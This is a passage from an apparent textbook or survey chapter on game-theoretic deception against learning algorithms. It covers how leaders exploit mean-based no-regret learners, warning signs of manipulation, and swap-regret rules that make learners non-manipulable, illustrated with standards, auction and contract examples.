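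### Reacting too late for the lie to pay

A leader can also make lying unprofitable by learning slowly. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study followers that plan ahead but care less about later rounds. If each round is worth a fraction γ of the one before, and the leader waits *D* rounds before it acts on any response, then a lie can gain the follower at most

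$$\frac{\gamma^{D}}{1-\gamma}$$

when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A long enough delay makes this smaller than any amount ε that the leader cares to name. The follower will then never give up more than ε in a round in order to mislead the leader.

Suppose each round of the standards game is worth 10% less to the second firm than the one before. The first firm could play A once, play B for the next 28 rounds whatever happened, and only then act on the response. A flexible firm that lied would lose 1 at once and gain 2 per round starting 29 rounds later. Those gains are worth 2 × 0.9²⁹/0.1, or about 0.94, which is less than the loss, so the firm would tell the truth. If each round were worth only 1% less than the one before, the gains would have to start 528 rounds later.

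The first firm can shorten the wait by playing A for 11 rounds and reacting only afterwards. A liar then has to give up 1 in each of those rounds, which is already too much for a firm that discounts by 10%. But the first firm earns nothing during those rounds if it is facing a genuine B-only firm. In the long run, it gets the honest payoffs, 3 from flexible firms and 1 from B-only firms. At *q* = 0.3, that is an average of 2.4 instead of 2.2, and honest B-only firms earn 3 again after the 11 rounds.

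Collecting responses in batches is useful more generally. A simple way to build in a delay is to run *D* copies of an ordinary learning method in turn, but this can multiply the leader's total loss by *D*. With batches, Haghtalab and colleagues often do much better. For a security game with *n* targets and *T* rounds, the total loss relative to the Stackelberg value grows roughly as

$$n\left(\log T+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

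so the follower's patience adds to the loss instead of multiplying it. For general games with finitely many actions, their bound does multiply the loss by 1/(1 − γ), but the loss per round still vanishes over time.

The learning method must also tolerate small lies. In the standards game, a flexible firm loses only 0.2 by choosing B when the first firm plays A 80% of the time, so lying may still benefit it, even if lying when A is certain would not. Haghtalab and colleagues' algorithm for security games allows for such lies. It keeps a lower limit on the protection each target needs. When the attacker strikes a target, the algorithm raises that target's limit to the protection it had in the trial, minus a small margin in case the attacker was lying. The number of trials needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of targets, whereas for the best previous method, designed for honest attackers,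 it grew with the cube of that number. If the leader doesn't know how patient the attacker is, it can run several copies of the algorithm with longer and longer delays and combine what they learn, though this is somewhat less efficient.

Delay cannot help against a follower that values all rounds equally, because the required wait becomes infinite. A rival firm that expects to be in the market for decades may value rounds almost equally. Delay is more promising when the follower is likely to leave soon, since a 10% chance of leaving after each round has the same effect as valuing each round 10% less than the one before.

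### Where these methods can fail

A report-contingent commitment works only if the follower believes it, and the leader may be tempted to break it. Once a second firm has reported "B only" under the two-thirds rule, the first firm can infer that the report is true and would earn more by simply playing B. If flexible firms expect it to do this, they will lie again. A first firm that deals with many partners has some reason to keep its commitment. At *q* = 0.3, breaking it would earn the firm an average of 2.4 until flexible firms noticed, and 1 after that. With a single partner, the firm would need a contract or a published program that it cannot change. Slow learners face the same temptation, because a flexible firm's first honest response gives the leader all the information it needs long before it is supposed to act.

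Random answers are also hard to check, because a partner that sees only one choice of standard cannot tell whether the first firm used the announced odds. An outside party could make the draw instead, or the partner could look at the first firm's record over many rounds.

The leader also needs to have roughly the right list of types. Suppose some flexible firms earn 6 from a match on B, not 3. Under the two-thirds rule they would lie, because lying would earn them 2 and telling the truth only 1. The first firm could deter them by playing A five-sixths of the time after a "B only" report. If *q* is still 0.3 and all other second firms are flexible, the first firm's average falls only from 2.2 to 2.15, but a genuine B-only firm now gets 0.5. A wrong estimate of *q* can hurt the first firm more. If 90% of second firms are really B-only, it earns 0.6 under the two-thirds rule, less than the 1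 it would get by believing every report.

The assumption that a liar keeps up its pretence matters more in some games than in others. In the standards game, a flexible firm facing the two-thirds rule earns 1 from B and 2/3 from A, so it has no reason to stop pretending. In the game with one guard, the attacker could report equal values, wait for the defender to settle on its nearly even split, and then strike the first target for an average of 1.5. Gan, Guo and colleagues set this possibility aside because the switch would alert the defender, but that would not deter an attacker who wants only one successful attack. Gan, Xu and colleagues leave the case open, but expect that a leader could still guarantee itself what it would earn with the best single strategy.

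A leader can at least check whether a follower's responses are consistent, because, as Birmpas and colleagues point out, any fixed set of payoffs imposes a pattern on them. If the second firm chooses A both when the first firm plays A 80% of the time and when the first firm plays it 100% of the time, the second firm should also choose A at 90%. This test catches liars only if they are careless. The attackers that Nguyen and Sinha studied do not need to imitate any one type. To plan for their lies in advance, the defender would have to announce an answer to every possible history of attacks, a far longer list than one answer per type.

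## How a player exploits a learner that trusts past behaviour

A deceiver like the pool shark builds up a pattern in order to break it, while one that fakes its preferences usually has to keep faking them for the whole game. Many standard learning rules are vulnerable to a player who breaks a pattern because they score each action by its total payoff since the first round, and after many rounds that total is slow to change.

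### A worked attack

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) describes a game in which this weakness does a lot of harm. The leader chooses Up or Down, and the learner chooses Left, Middle or Right. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, and the 0.1 could be any small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
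| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

An honest leader can average at most 0, which is the game's Stackelberg value. It would like to play Down while the learner plays Right, but if it commits to Down more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle and the leader loses 2. If it plays Up between 50% and about 91% of the time, the learner chooses Right, but the leader loses 2 at least as often as it gains 2. If it plays Up more often than that, the learner chooses Left and the leader gets 0.

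Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner follows the leader, always choosing the action with the highest total so far. The deceiver plays Up for the first 500 rounds and Down for the last 500. The table shows what each of the learner's actions would have earned by then. It ignores the first round, when all the totals are equal.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Learner's next choice | Leader's total payoff |
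|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right | 0 |
| 775 | −225 | −225 | 0 | Right | 450 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | (game ends) | 900 |

When the leader switches to Down, Middle becomes the best reply, but its total from the first half is −500, and it needs the whole second half to catch up. Left loses its lead after 50 rounds, and the learner then switches to Right, whose total is still 0. From then on the leader earns 2 per round, which brings its average over the whole game to 0.9. Replacing the 0.1 in the table with a smaller positive number would bring this average closer to 1.

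The same sequence works against any *mean-based learner*, one that rarely plays an action whose average payoff so far is clearly below the best. Formally, if an action's total payoff so far trails another's by more than γ*n* in a game of *n* rounds, the learner plays the worse action with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks to zero as *n* grows. Mean-based learners include exponential weights, its usual variant for learners that see only their own payoffs, and a version of follow the leader that adds random bonuses to the totals. The deceiver does not need to know which of these rules the learner uses.

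Randomising weakens the attack in short games. Against an exponential-weights learner with the standard learning rate, the leader would average only about 0.26 over 1,000 rounds, because the learner often plays something other than Left while Left's lead is small. Over 100,000 rounds, the leader would average about 0.8.

The trick in this game works only once. By round 1,000, Left trails by 450, and the leader would have to play Up for another 4,500 rounds, losing 2 in each, before Left led again. The leader therefore needs some idea of when the game will end, but it loses little by guessing wrong. If the game stops early, it has done no worse than with honest play, and if the game goes on, it can keep its 900 by mixing Up and Down about equally.

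### Where the attack can and cannot work

Deng and colleagues treat the learner's totals as a position that the leader steers. With three actions, only the two gaps between the totals matter, so the position is a point on a plane. The plane has three regions, one for each action that can have the highest total. Each of the leader's actions moves the point in a fixed direction, and the leader's payoff depends on the region the point is in. The deceiver above moves the point across Left's region and into Right's, then stops at the border with Middle's.

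Lengthening every stage of a route by the same factor does not change the average payoff, so a plan can be scaled to fit any long game. Deng and colleagues conjectured that the best route never needs more straight stages than the learner has actions, although the leader may have to repeat those stages in a loop. They did not prove this or find a general way to compute the best route.

Some situations are provably safe. If the learner has only two actions or the game is zero-sum, a learner with vanishing regret concedes no more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run. In a zero-sum game, vanishing regret secures the learner its maximin value, so the leader gets no more than it could get honestly. The two-action result protects both firms in the standards game if their learning rules have vanishing regret. A learner with vanishing swap regret is safe in every game of this kind,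 because for each action it checks whether another would have done better in the rounds where it played that action.

So this attack is a particular danger in coopetitive games. A designer who tests exponential weights only in zero-sum games will not see it.

### Selling to a buyer that learns

The attack first appeared in work on auctions. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) considers a seller who offers one item per round to a single buyer. The item is worth 1/4 to the buyer half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, for an average of 1/2. The buyer uses a mean-based rule and keeps separate totals for each value. A seller with a fixed price can earn at most 1/4 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds.

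Suppose the seller instead gives the item away for 600 rounds and then charges 1. When the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer, each free round adds 1/4 to the record for buying and each paid round subtracts 3/4. The record stays positive until round 800, so the buyer keeps paying 1 for something worth 1/4 until then. When the item is worth 1/2, the record stays positive until the final round. The seller makes 200 sales between rounds 601 and 800 and sells in half of the remaining 400 rounds, for a total revenue of 400.

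With a larger menu of bids, the seller can time the free and expensive periods so that the buyer always buys but gains almost nothing. Revenue then approaches 600, the entire value of the trade. The same schedule works whatever the buyer's values are and however often each occurs. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to several buyers. Free items are a problem with several buyers, because the seller can collect the full value only if the item always goes to the buyer who values it most.

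A buyer can reduce the damage by never bidding more than the item is worth to it. But the seller can still earn 350 in the example if it accepts only bids of 1/2 for the first 400 rounds and then also accepts bids of 1/4. A buyer who values the item at 1 keeps bidding 1/2 until the end, because that bid has been profitable for longer.

Braverman and colleagues argue that only someone who knows the seller's plan would find it obvious that the buyer should stop overpaying. The buyer sees that prices have risen but doesn't know whether they will stay high. They cite research showing that most bidding on the search engine Bing is consistent with low regret, but their evidence that sellers adjust minimum prices in response to past bids is only anecdotal. The example therefore shows that a seller could exploit a buyer this way, but not that real sellers do.

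### How large the deception bonus can be

Ahmadi and colleagues study *count-based* learners, which respond only to how often the other player has taken each action and ignore the order. Some count over the whole game and others only over the last *m* rounds. Most of the paper's examples use follow the leader, a learner whose every move the deceiver can predict.

The deception bonus is zero if one of the learner's actions is best whatever the deceiver does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, no history of play would persuade the learner to cooperate, so the deceiver gains nothing by building up a false one.

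In other games, the bonus grows with every round. Suppose two players play matching pennies, where the learner wins 1 from the deceiver if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The learner can also sit out for a tiny reward. An honest leader's best strategy is to show heads and tails equally often, which earns it nothing. A deceiver can do better by alternating, starting with tails:

| Round | Deceiver shows | Learner's choice | Deceiver earns |
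|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tails | Heads (by default) | 1 |
| 2 | Heads | Tails, the more common so far | 1 |
| 3 | Tails | Sits out, as the counts are level | 0 |
| 4 | Heads | Tails, the more common so far | 1 |
| 5 | Tails | Sits out, as the counts are level | 0 |

Rounds 4 and 5 then repeat forever, so the deceiver earns about half a point per round. The learner misses this simple pattern because it can't distinguish heads followed by tails from tails followed by heads.

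A small change to the rules makes the bonus as large as we like. Suppose the deceiver has a third action that wins it, say, 1,000 at the learner's expense, but only if the learner is sitting out. An honest leader can hardly ever use this action, because the learner would stop sitting out. The deceiver shows tails, then heads, and wins the 1,000 in round 3. After that loss the learner never sits out again, so the deceiver can win 1 in each remaining round by showing the opposite of what the learner expects.

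A deceiver sometimes needs a very long build-up. In another of Ahmadi and colleagues' games, the deceiver earns nothing except a jackpot, and the learner makes the jackpot available only when the totals of all its other actions are exactly zero. Four of the deceiver's actions shift these totals by 11, 13, 17 and 19. To cancel the shifts, the deceiver has to play the first of these actions 13 × 17 × 19 = 4,199 times and the others in proportion. It therefore can't reach the jackpot until round 12,901, and a deceiver that repeated any short pattern would get nothing.

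### Computing the best deception

When the deceiver has few actions, it can find its best sequence exactly by *dynamic programming*, which builds the solution to a long game from the solutions to shorter ones. Let *c* be a list of how often the deceiver has played each action, and let *V*(*c*) be the most it could have earned with those counts. Then

$$V(c)=\max_{i:\,c_i\geq 1}\bigl[V(c-e_i)+u(a_i,f(c-e_i))\bigr]$$

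Here $c-e_i$ is the same list with one fewer play of action $a_i$, *f* gives the learner's response to those counts, and *u* is the deceiver's payoff. The formula takes the highest value over all choices of the most recent action. The deceiver fills in a table of these values for one round, then two, and so on. For 1,000 rounds, the table has about 500,000 entries with two actions, which is easy for a computer, but about 3 × 10²³ with ten.

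Ahmadi and colleagues describe a shortcut for exploiting a learner that remembers only the last *m* rounds, which divides the game into blocks of *m* rounds. The deceiver uses one block to fill the learner's memory with a useful history and the next to profit from it. If payoffs are never negative, this earns at least half of the best possible total, because the best sequence must earn at least half its total in either the odd blocks or the even ones.

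The deceiver can also exploit a learner whose exact rule it doesn't know, provided it has a list of candidate rules with the same memory length. It works out the best two-block sequence against each candidate, tries them in turn, and gradually concentrates on the one that earns the most. In the long run, this also earns about half of the best possible total. The guarantee requires a "blank" action that gives both players a payoff of zero, so that the deceiver can clear the learner's memory, and few real games have such an action.

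No efficient method is likely to work for every game. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that, against follow the leader, even guaranteeing a fixed fraction of the best possible payoff is NP-hard. They construct games in which the deceiver can get a large payoff only if its earlier moves solve a logic puzzle. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, similarly prove that, against exponential weights, any efficient method must fall short of the best sequence of moves by a fixed amount per round in some games. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extend this to a broad class of mean-based learners and show that the problem stays hard even if the deceiver can randomise in every round.

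Ahmadi and colleagues' hardness result covers zero-sum games because follow the leader does not have vanishing regret. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that zero-sum games are easy for a deceiver when the learner does have vanishing regret. The deceiver can play a best response to the learner's current probabilities, and its average payoff will approach the best possible.

A designer should not rely on this hardness for protection. The proofs show that the best deception is hard to find in worst-case games, which get larger as the number of rounds grows. A deceiver only has to get more than the Stackelberg value to benefit, and in Deng and colleagues' game a plan simple enough to state in one sentence achieves that. Assos and colleagues list special cases that others have solved efficiently, including games with two actions per player and learners with short memories.

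Not knowing the learner's payoffs is a more practical obstacle. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes games in which a leader that starts without this knowledge needs exponentially many rounds, relative to the number of actions, to find even its best honest strategy against a mean-based learner. Each new experiment has to outweigh all the earlier play before the learner responds to it. The learner's slow reactions therefore hinder a deceiver that still has to discover the payoffs, though they help one that already knows them.

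### What happens in random games

Ahmadi and colleagues estimated how much a player typically gains from deception by computing the bonus against follow the leader in random games, with each payoff drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. One set of experiments fixed the length at 25 rounds and varied the number of actions, and another used three actions and varied the length. They used 500 games for each combination.

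The average bonus was consistently low in games where the two players' payoffs were independent, and much larger in zero-sum games. In both kinds of game, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. More available actions raised the bonus in zero-sum games but made little difference in the others. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that deception is useful in competitive settings but gains little when the players can cooperate.

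That conclusion depends on the learner. The large gains in zero-sum games come from exploiting a predictable opponent. A learning rule with vanishing regret would eliminate those gains in the long run, but not the gains in mixed-interest games like Deng and colleagues'. A low average in random games is also weak evidence about a particular game in which one player badly wants the other to choose the wrong action.

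### Warning signs in the learner's own records

Ordinary regret does not reveal the attack. In the 1,000-round example, the learner gained 50 from Left in the first half, lost 50 in the next 50 rounds and then earned nothing from Right. Its total was zero, and playing the same action in every round would not have earned more, so its regret was also zero.

Hartline blames the learner's slow reaction on stale averages. The learner would find the problem if it kept a separate record for each action it played. By round 600, it has played Right 50 times, and Middle would have earned 50 more in those rounds. But over the whole game, Middle is still 400 behind. When the two comparisons disagree this much, the learner's history is probably no longer a good guide.

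The order of the other player's moves is also informative. The deceiver plays Up 500 times and then Down 500 times. A fair coin tossed 1,000 times might give the same totals, but it would almost never produce a run of even 20, let alone 500. The deceiver could hide the change a little by scattering its first 50 Downs among the Ups, because Left would keep its lead for long enough. It would still need about 450 Downs in a row to collect its full gain.

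In the matching-pennies game, the learner loses every time it shows a coin. Against an opponent choosing at random, it would lose ten times in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts, so such a streak suggests that the opponent can predict the learner's moves.

Unusual generosity can also be a sign of deception, as when the seller gives the item away for 600 rounds. But the learner can recognise a sacrifice only if it knows roughly what the other player wants, and some deceivers don't sacrifice anything. In Deng and colleagues' game, the leader gets 0 when the learner plays Left, whether the leader plays Up or Down, so it gives up no payoff during its long build-up.

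Some of these checks also require the learner to know what its other actions would have earned. Right earns the learner 0 whether the leader plays Up or Down, so a learner that saw only the payoffs it received would notice 50 bad rounds with Left, switch to Right, and find nothing odd in the next 450 rounds.

An honest partner can leave a similar record. A supplier's costs may rise, a shop may end an introductory offer, or the other player may also be learning and have changed its strategy. The learner cannot tell from the change alone whether anyone meant to deceive it, but it should give less weight to its old totals either way.

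## Using learning rules that cannot be manipulated over time

Rules that minimise swap regret can protect a learner against the Up and Down attack by keeping a separate record for each action it plays. These rules are *non-manipulable*, meaning that in the long run an opponent gains nothing by varying its strategy over time rather than keeping one fixed strategy. The learner doesn't have to detect deception or know what the opponent wants.

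### One regret minimiser for each action

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour published the standard construction in 2007. It turns any rule with vanishing regret, such as exponential weights, into a rule with vanishing swap regret. The learner runs one copy of the original rule for each of its actions. Copy A answers for the rounds in which the learner plays A, and its task is to find out whether another action would have done better in those rounds. As Hartline presents the construction, each round has four steps:

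1. Each copy recommends a mixed strategy.
2. The learner combines the recommendations into a single set of probabilities.
3. It draws its action from those probabilities.
4. It tells each copy what every action would have paid in that round, multiplied by the probability it gave to that copy's own action.

The second step is the clever one. If copy *a* recommends action *b* with probability $q_a(b)$, the learner chooses probabilities *P* such that, for every action *b*,

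$$P(b)=\sum_a P(a)\,q_a(b)$$

*P* is a *stationary distribution*, and at least one always exists. Suppose in the standards game that copy A recommends A 90% of the time and copy B recommends A 30% of the time. The learner then plays A with probability 3/4, because 3/4 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.3 = 3/4.

With these probabilities, drawing an action directly from *P* is the same as drawing a copy from *P* and following its recommendation. The learner therefore earns exactly what its copies' recommendations earn. Each copy earns nearly as much as the best substitute for its own action would have earned in its share of the play. Adding this up over *k* copies, the learner's swap regret is at most *k* times the regret of a single copy. With exponential weights and payoffs between 0 and *h*, Hartline gives a slightly better bound after *n* rounds:

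$$\text{Swap regret}\leq 2h\sqrt{\frac{k\ln k}{n}}$$

A learner that sees only its own payoffs can use the same construction with estimated payoffs, although it will learn more slowly.

### Replaying the Up and Down attack

In the attack, the leader played Up for 500 rounds, then Down for 500, averaging 0.9 per round in a game whose Stackelberg value is 0. The table shows the same attack against a learner with separate copies. For simplicity, each copy uses the follow-the-leader rule, and a copy with no record yet recommends its own action.

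| After round | Copy in charge | Its record for Left, Middle, Right | Learner's next choice | Leader's total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Left's | 50, −500, 0 | Left | 0 |
| 550 | Left's | 0, −450, 0 | Right | 0 |
| 551 | Right's | −1, 1, 0 | Middle | 2 |
| 1,000 | Middle's | −449, 449, 0 | (game ends) | −896 |

The attack works as planned until round 551. The learner abandons Left and tries Right, which gives the leader 2. But Right's copy was not active while the leader was playing Up, so it has no record of Middle's loss of 500. After a single round of Down, it recommends Middle, and the leader loses 2 in every remaining round.

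A subtler leader could try to keep the learner playing Right. It would have to play Up at least as often as Down in the rounds when the learner plays Right, since otherwise Middle would look better to the learner. It would then earn at most 0 from those rounds, which it could also have earned without deception.

Real copies have to randomise, so they change their recommendations gradually, and the leader can gain something while they are changing. The proof that the rule is non-manipulable also bounds this gain.

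### Why varying the strategy stops paying

Take one of the learner's actions, *b*, and suppose that the learner will play *b* whenever it is within *r* of a best response. Let $S_b(r)$ be the most that the leader could then earn per round from *b* with one fixed mixed strategy. If *r* is zero, *b* must be a true best response, so $S_b(0)$ is at most the Stackelberg value *V*. As *r* rises, the leader has more strategies to choose from, but its best payoff cannot jump. It rises along a series of straight lines, each no steeper than the last. If *b* is never a best response, the leader can use it only once *r* reaches some positive minimum. In every case, some constant *C* is large enough that

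$$S_b(r)\leq V+C\,r$$

Now sort the rounds of a real game by the learner's action. Let $\beta_b$ be the share of rounds in which it played *b*, and let $\rho_b$ be how much more it would have earned per round in those rounds with the best substitute. The leader's moves in those rounds amount to some mixed strategy against which *b* was within $\rho_b$ of a best response. The leader therefore averaged at most $S_b(\rho_b)$ in them, and over the whole game

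$$\text{leader's average}\leq\sum_b\beta_b\,S_b(\rho_b)\leq\sum_b\beta_b\,(V+C\rho_b)=V+C\times\text{swap regret}$$

As swap regret vanishes, so does anything the leader earns above *V*. This holds for any order of the leader's moves, so the leader cannot avoid the limit by timing them cleverly. Conversely, among rules with vanishing regret, only those with vanishing swap regret are non-manipulable whatever the opponent's payoffs are.

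In the Up and Down game, *C* is 2. If the leader plays Up with probability *p* while the learner plays Right, the leader earns 2 − 4*p*, which is twice the 1 − 2*p* the learner would gain by switching to Middle. In the original attack, the leader likewise averaged 0.9, twice the ordinary learner's swap regret of 0.45.

The bound for Blum and Mansour's construction then limits the leader to about 0.05 per round over 100,000 rounds, compared with the 0.8 it would earn against plain exponential weights. Over 1,000 rounds, the limit rises to 0.46, but the same attack earns only about 0.26 against plain exponential weights, so the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement. In short games, a designer should test the rule rather than rely on the bound.

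### Small regret can still hide a large loss of control

In some games *C* is much larger than 2. Hartline gives an example in which the learner barely cares what it does. With one of its payoffs set to 0.01, the game is:

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Up** | 1, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| **Leader plays Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The leader wants the learner to play Left while the leader plays Up. But if the leader plays Up with any positive probability, the learner's best response is Right, so the Stackelberg value is 0. If the learner plays Left anyway while the leader plays Up half the time, the learner's average regret is only 0.005, but the leader earns 0.5 per round. In general, *C* is 1 divided by the learner's small payoff. Here that payoff is 0.01, so *C* is 100.

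How long this lasts depends on the scale of the learner's other payoffs. If the most it can earn is 0.01, it can set its learning rate for payoffs of that size, and its guaranteed swap regret falls to 0.005 within a few dozen rounds. But if the leader has a third action against which Right earns the learner 1 more than Left, the learner must allow for payoffs of 1 even if the leader never uses that action. Reaching the same guarantee then takes about 220,000 rounds.

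The leader doesn't need a deceptive plan. With only two actions, plain exponential weights also has vanishing swap regret. If the learner sets its learning rate for 20,000 rounds and payoffs of up to 1, a leader that plays Up throughout averages about 0.36, because the learner responds slowly to a payoff difference of 0.01.

A firm that cares only about its own earnings can ignore such a small loss, but one that also wants to finish ahead of its opponent should check how much the opponent would gain from the learner's small mistakes.

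### The menu that a learner offers

Another way to see why the rule works is to consider which long-run outcomes the opponent can bring about once the learner has committed to it. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) calls the set of these outcomes the rule's *menu*. Each item on the menu is a table of how often every pair of actions occurs, which is enough to work out both players' average payoffs. The menu also includes every weighted average of its items, and the opponent picks the item it likes best.

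If the first firm in the standards game uses a rule with vanishing swap regret, its menu consists of these four items and their blends:

| Second firm's fixed strategy | First firm's response | First firm gets | Second firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | 3 | 1 |
| A a quarter of the time | A | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| A a quarter of the time | B | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Always B | B | 1 | 3 |

A blend is never worth more to the second firm than the best item in it. The second firm can therefore do no better than choose one of the four items, and it can get any of them, or come as close as it likes, with a fixed strategy. This holds whatever the second firm's payoffs are, so the first firm does not need to know them.

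The menus of mean-based learners include the outcome of the original Up and Down attack, but the menu of a rule with vanishing swap regret does not. In that attack, the leader always played Down when the learner played Right, but Right is a best response only if the leader plays Up at least half the time.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that all rules with vanishing swap regret have the same menu, meaning they give an opponent the same long-run opportunities. A designer can therefore choose among these rules by their speed and the computation they need. Except in games with certain kinds of ties, every rule with vanishing regret has a menu that includes everything on the swap-regret menu and may include more.

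Menus also provide a better measure of how exposed a learner is to manipulation. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) uses the distance between a rule's possible outcomes and the menu for vanishing swap regret. Unlike regret, this distance does not depend on the units of the learner's payoffs. In Hartline's example, the outcome with a regret of 0.005 is about 0.58 away from the menu, and this distance stays the same however small the learner's payoff becomes.

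### Games with private information or several moves

The buyer in the previous section knows what an item is worth before bidding, so they are playing a *Bayesian game*, in which players have private information. Poker and bargaining are *sequential games*, in which a player moves several times. In both kinds of game, a strategy is a plan that says what to do in each situation, and ordinary swap regret is not well defined.

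Suppose a firm learns whether demand is high or low before it chooses a standard, and it chooses A half the time in either case. It may be tossing a coin between "always A" and "always B", or between "A if demand is high, B if low" and the reverse. An observer can't tell which, because each round has only one level of demand. But the firm's swap regret depends on which plans it was mixing, because swap regret measures how much better the firm could have done by replacing each plan with another.

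One solution is to treat every complete plan as a separate action, but the number of plans soon becomes unmanageable. A buyer with ten possible values and five possible bids has almost ten million plans. Another solution is to allow only substitutions that follow a simple linear formula. Efficient rules can minimise the resulting regret, but minimising it does not make them safe from manipulation.

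The 2025 paper proposes *profile swap regret*, which starts from the overall record of play. Break the record into parts, in each of which both players seem to be using a fixed strategy. For each part, work out how much more the learner would have earned with a best response, then average over the parts. Of all the ways to break up the record, use the one that gives the lowest figure:

$$\min\sum_k\lambda_k\Bigl(\max_x u_L(x,y_k)-u_L(x_k,y_k)\Bigr)$$

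Here $\lambda_k$ is the weight of part *k*, $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the learner's and the opponent's strategies in it, and $u_L$ is the learner's payoff. The result is zero if the record can be written as a mixture of fixed opponent strategies, each paired with a best response by the learner. A non-manipulable learner's menu contains exactly these mixtures. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that a learner in these games is non-manipulable if and only if its profile swap regret vanishes.

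They also give an efficient learning rule that achieves this by steering the average record towards the safe menu. The opponent's total gain above its Stackelberg value grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so this excess per round approaches zero.

Although a learner can keep profile swap regret low, measuring it from a record of play is NP-hard, even in Bayesian games. An auditor may therefore have to inspect the learning rule itself, because working out from the record alone whether someone manipulated the learner might take too long. The learner also has to see the opponent's strategies. If it sees only what its own plans would have earned, it needs to minimise a stricter kind of regret to be safe.

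### Several learners facing one manipulator

Everything so far concerns one learner and one opponent. But an online marketplace may have many sellers, each with its own pricing algorithm, and an owner who sees all their data. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that the owner may be able to manipulate these algorithms as a group even if it could not manipulate any of them individually.

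In their example, the owner and two learners each choose 0 or 1. Each learner earns 1 if it matches the owner, and the owner earns 1 if the learners choose differently from each other. Both learners use Blum and Mansour's construction. They see the same history, so they choose 1 with the same probability *p*, but they draw their actions independently. The owner's expected payoff in a round is then

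$$2p(1-p)=\tfrac12-2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

This is highest when *p* is 1/2. If the owner alternates between 0 and 1, *p* stays very close to 1/2 and the owner earns almost 0.5 per round. If it tosses a fair coin, one number will usually come up more often by chance. Both learners then favour that number, so they agree more often and the owner earns less. No other fixed strategy avoids this problem.

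The proof shows that the owner gains at least about 0.00001 per round by alternating, although its formulas suggest that the true gain is nearer 0.014. The learners lose almost nothing, because each matches the owner about half the time with or without the manipulation. The example therefore proves that learning rules that are safe individually can be unsafe together, but it is not evidence that sellers would lose much. Collina and colleagues value joint non-manipulability largely because it makes the owner's behaviour easier to predict.

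If the learners shared a private source of random numbers, they could act as a single player and use the ordinary guarantee. Competing sellers may not trust each other enough for this, and regulators often restrict what they can share. Collina and colleagues therefore give a method that needs no shared randomness. The learners must know each other's payoffs, but they don't need to know the owner's.

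The method steers play towards outcomes in which the owner holds a fixed strategy and the learners play a Nash equilibrium among themselves. After each round, the learners calculate how far play has strayed from these outcomes and in what direction. They then construct a hypothetical game in which the owner is rewarded for pushing play further in that direction, while their own payoffs stay the same. Each learner computes the same Nash equilibrium of this game and plays its part. In that equilibrium the hypothetical owner is already pushing as hard as it can, so the real owner cannot push play further than the method has allowed for. After *T* rounds, play is at most $\sqrt{2/T}$ away from the target outcomes, or 0.014 after 10,000 rounds. A further step ensures that a fixed strategy can get the owner any outcome it could get by varying its play.

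Computing a Nash equilibrium in every round is a serious drawback because no known method is fast in every game. Collina and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable in general. They start with any two-player game played by learners and add an owner whose actions don't affect them. Each of the owner's actions gives it a payoff equal to what one of the learners would gain by switching to a particular action. Whenever the learners are not close to a Nash equilibrium, one of them would gain by switching, so the owner can get a payoff equal to that gain. Learners that keep the owner's payoff near zero must therefore be finding approximate equilibria, so a fast joint rule for doing this would also be a fast way to compute them. Other researchers have found efficient rules for single-item auctions, which have more structure.

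The coordinated method also depends on every learner following it. As a safeguard, each learner can compare its payoffs with what they should be if the others are cooperating. If the gap becomes too large, the learner switches permanently to Blum and Mansour's construction, which restores its individual guarantee but not the joint one. This comparison requires each learner to choose at random some of the time, about 10% in a game of 10,000 rounds. The results are very recent, and Collina and colleagues disclose that ChatGPT produced the first version of the algorithm and helped with later proofs, so independent checks would be valuable.

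### Giving up the lead

A non-manipulable learner can still do badly because its opponent keeps the advantage of leading. In the standards game, the second firm's favourite item on the menu is "always B", so the first firm learns to match it and earns 1. The first firm could have earned 3 by insisting on A against a firm willing to follow.

Switching to another rule with vanishing regret does not help, because its menu would include that item too. To get 3, the first firm has to keep playing A and accept regret if the second firm refuses to follow. This gives it a higher average payoff only if fewer than two-thirds of second firms are B-only firms, which cannot build on A.

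Neither rule is better against every opponent. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2024) call a rule *Pareto-optimal* if no other rule does at least as well against every possible opponent and clearly better against some. They assume that the opponent knows the rule and exploits it as fully as possible. They prove that every rule with vanishing swap regret is Pareto-optimal, while exponential weights and several related rules are not in some games. In those games, a designer could replace exponential weights with another rule, not necessarily one with vanishing swap regret, that does at least as well against every opponent in the long run and better against at least one.

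### When being manipulated pays

The 2024 paper also cites work on contracts in which both sides gain if the learner can be manipulated. For example, a worker might choose low, medium or high effort in each round, which brings in revenue of 1, 1.8 or 3 and costs the worker 0, 0.4 or 1.3. The employer chooses what share of the revenue to pay, and the worker learns the share only after choosing how hard to work.

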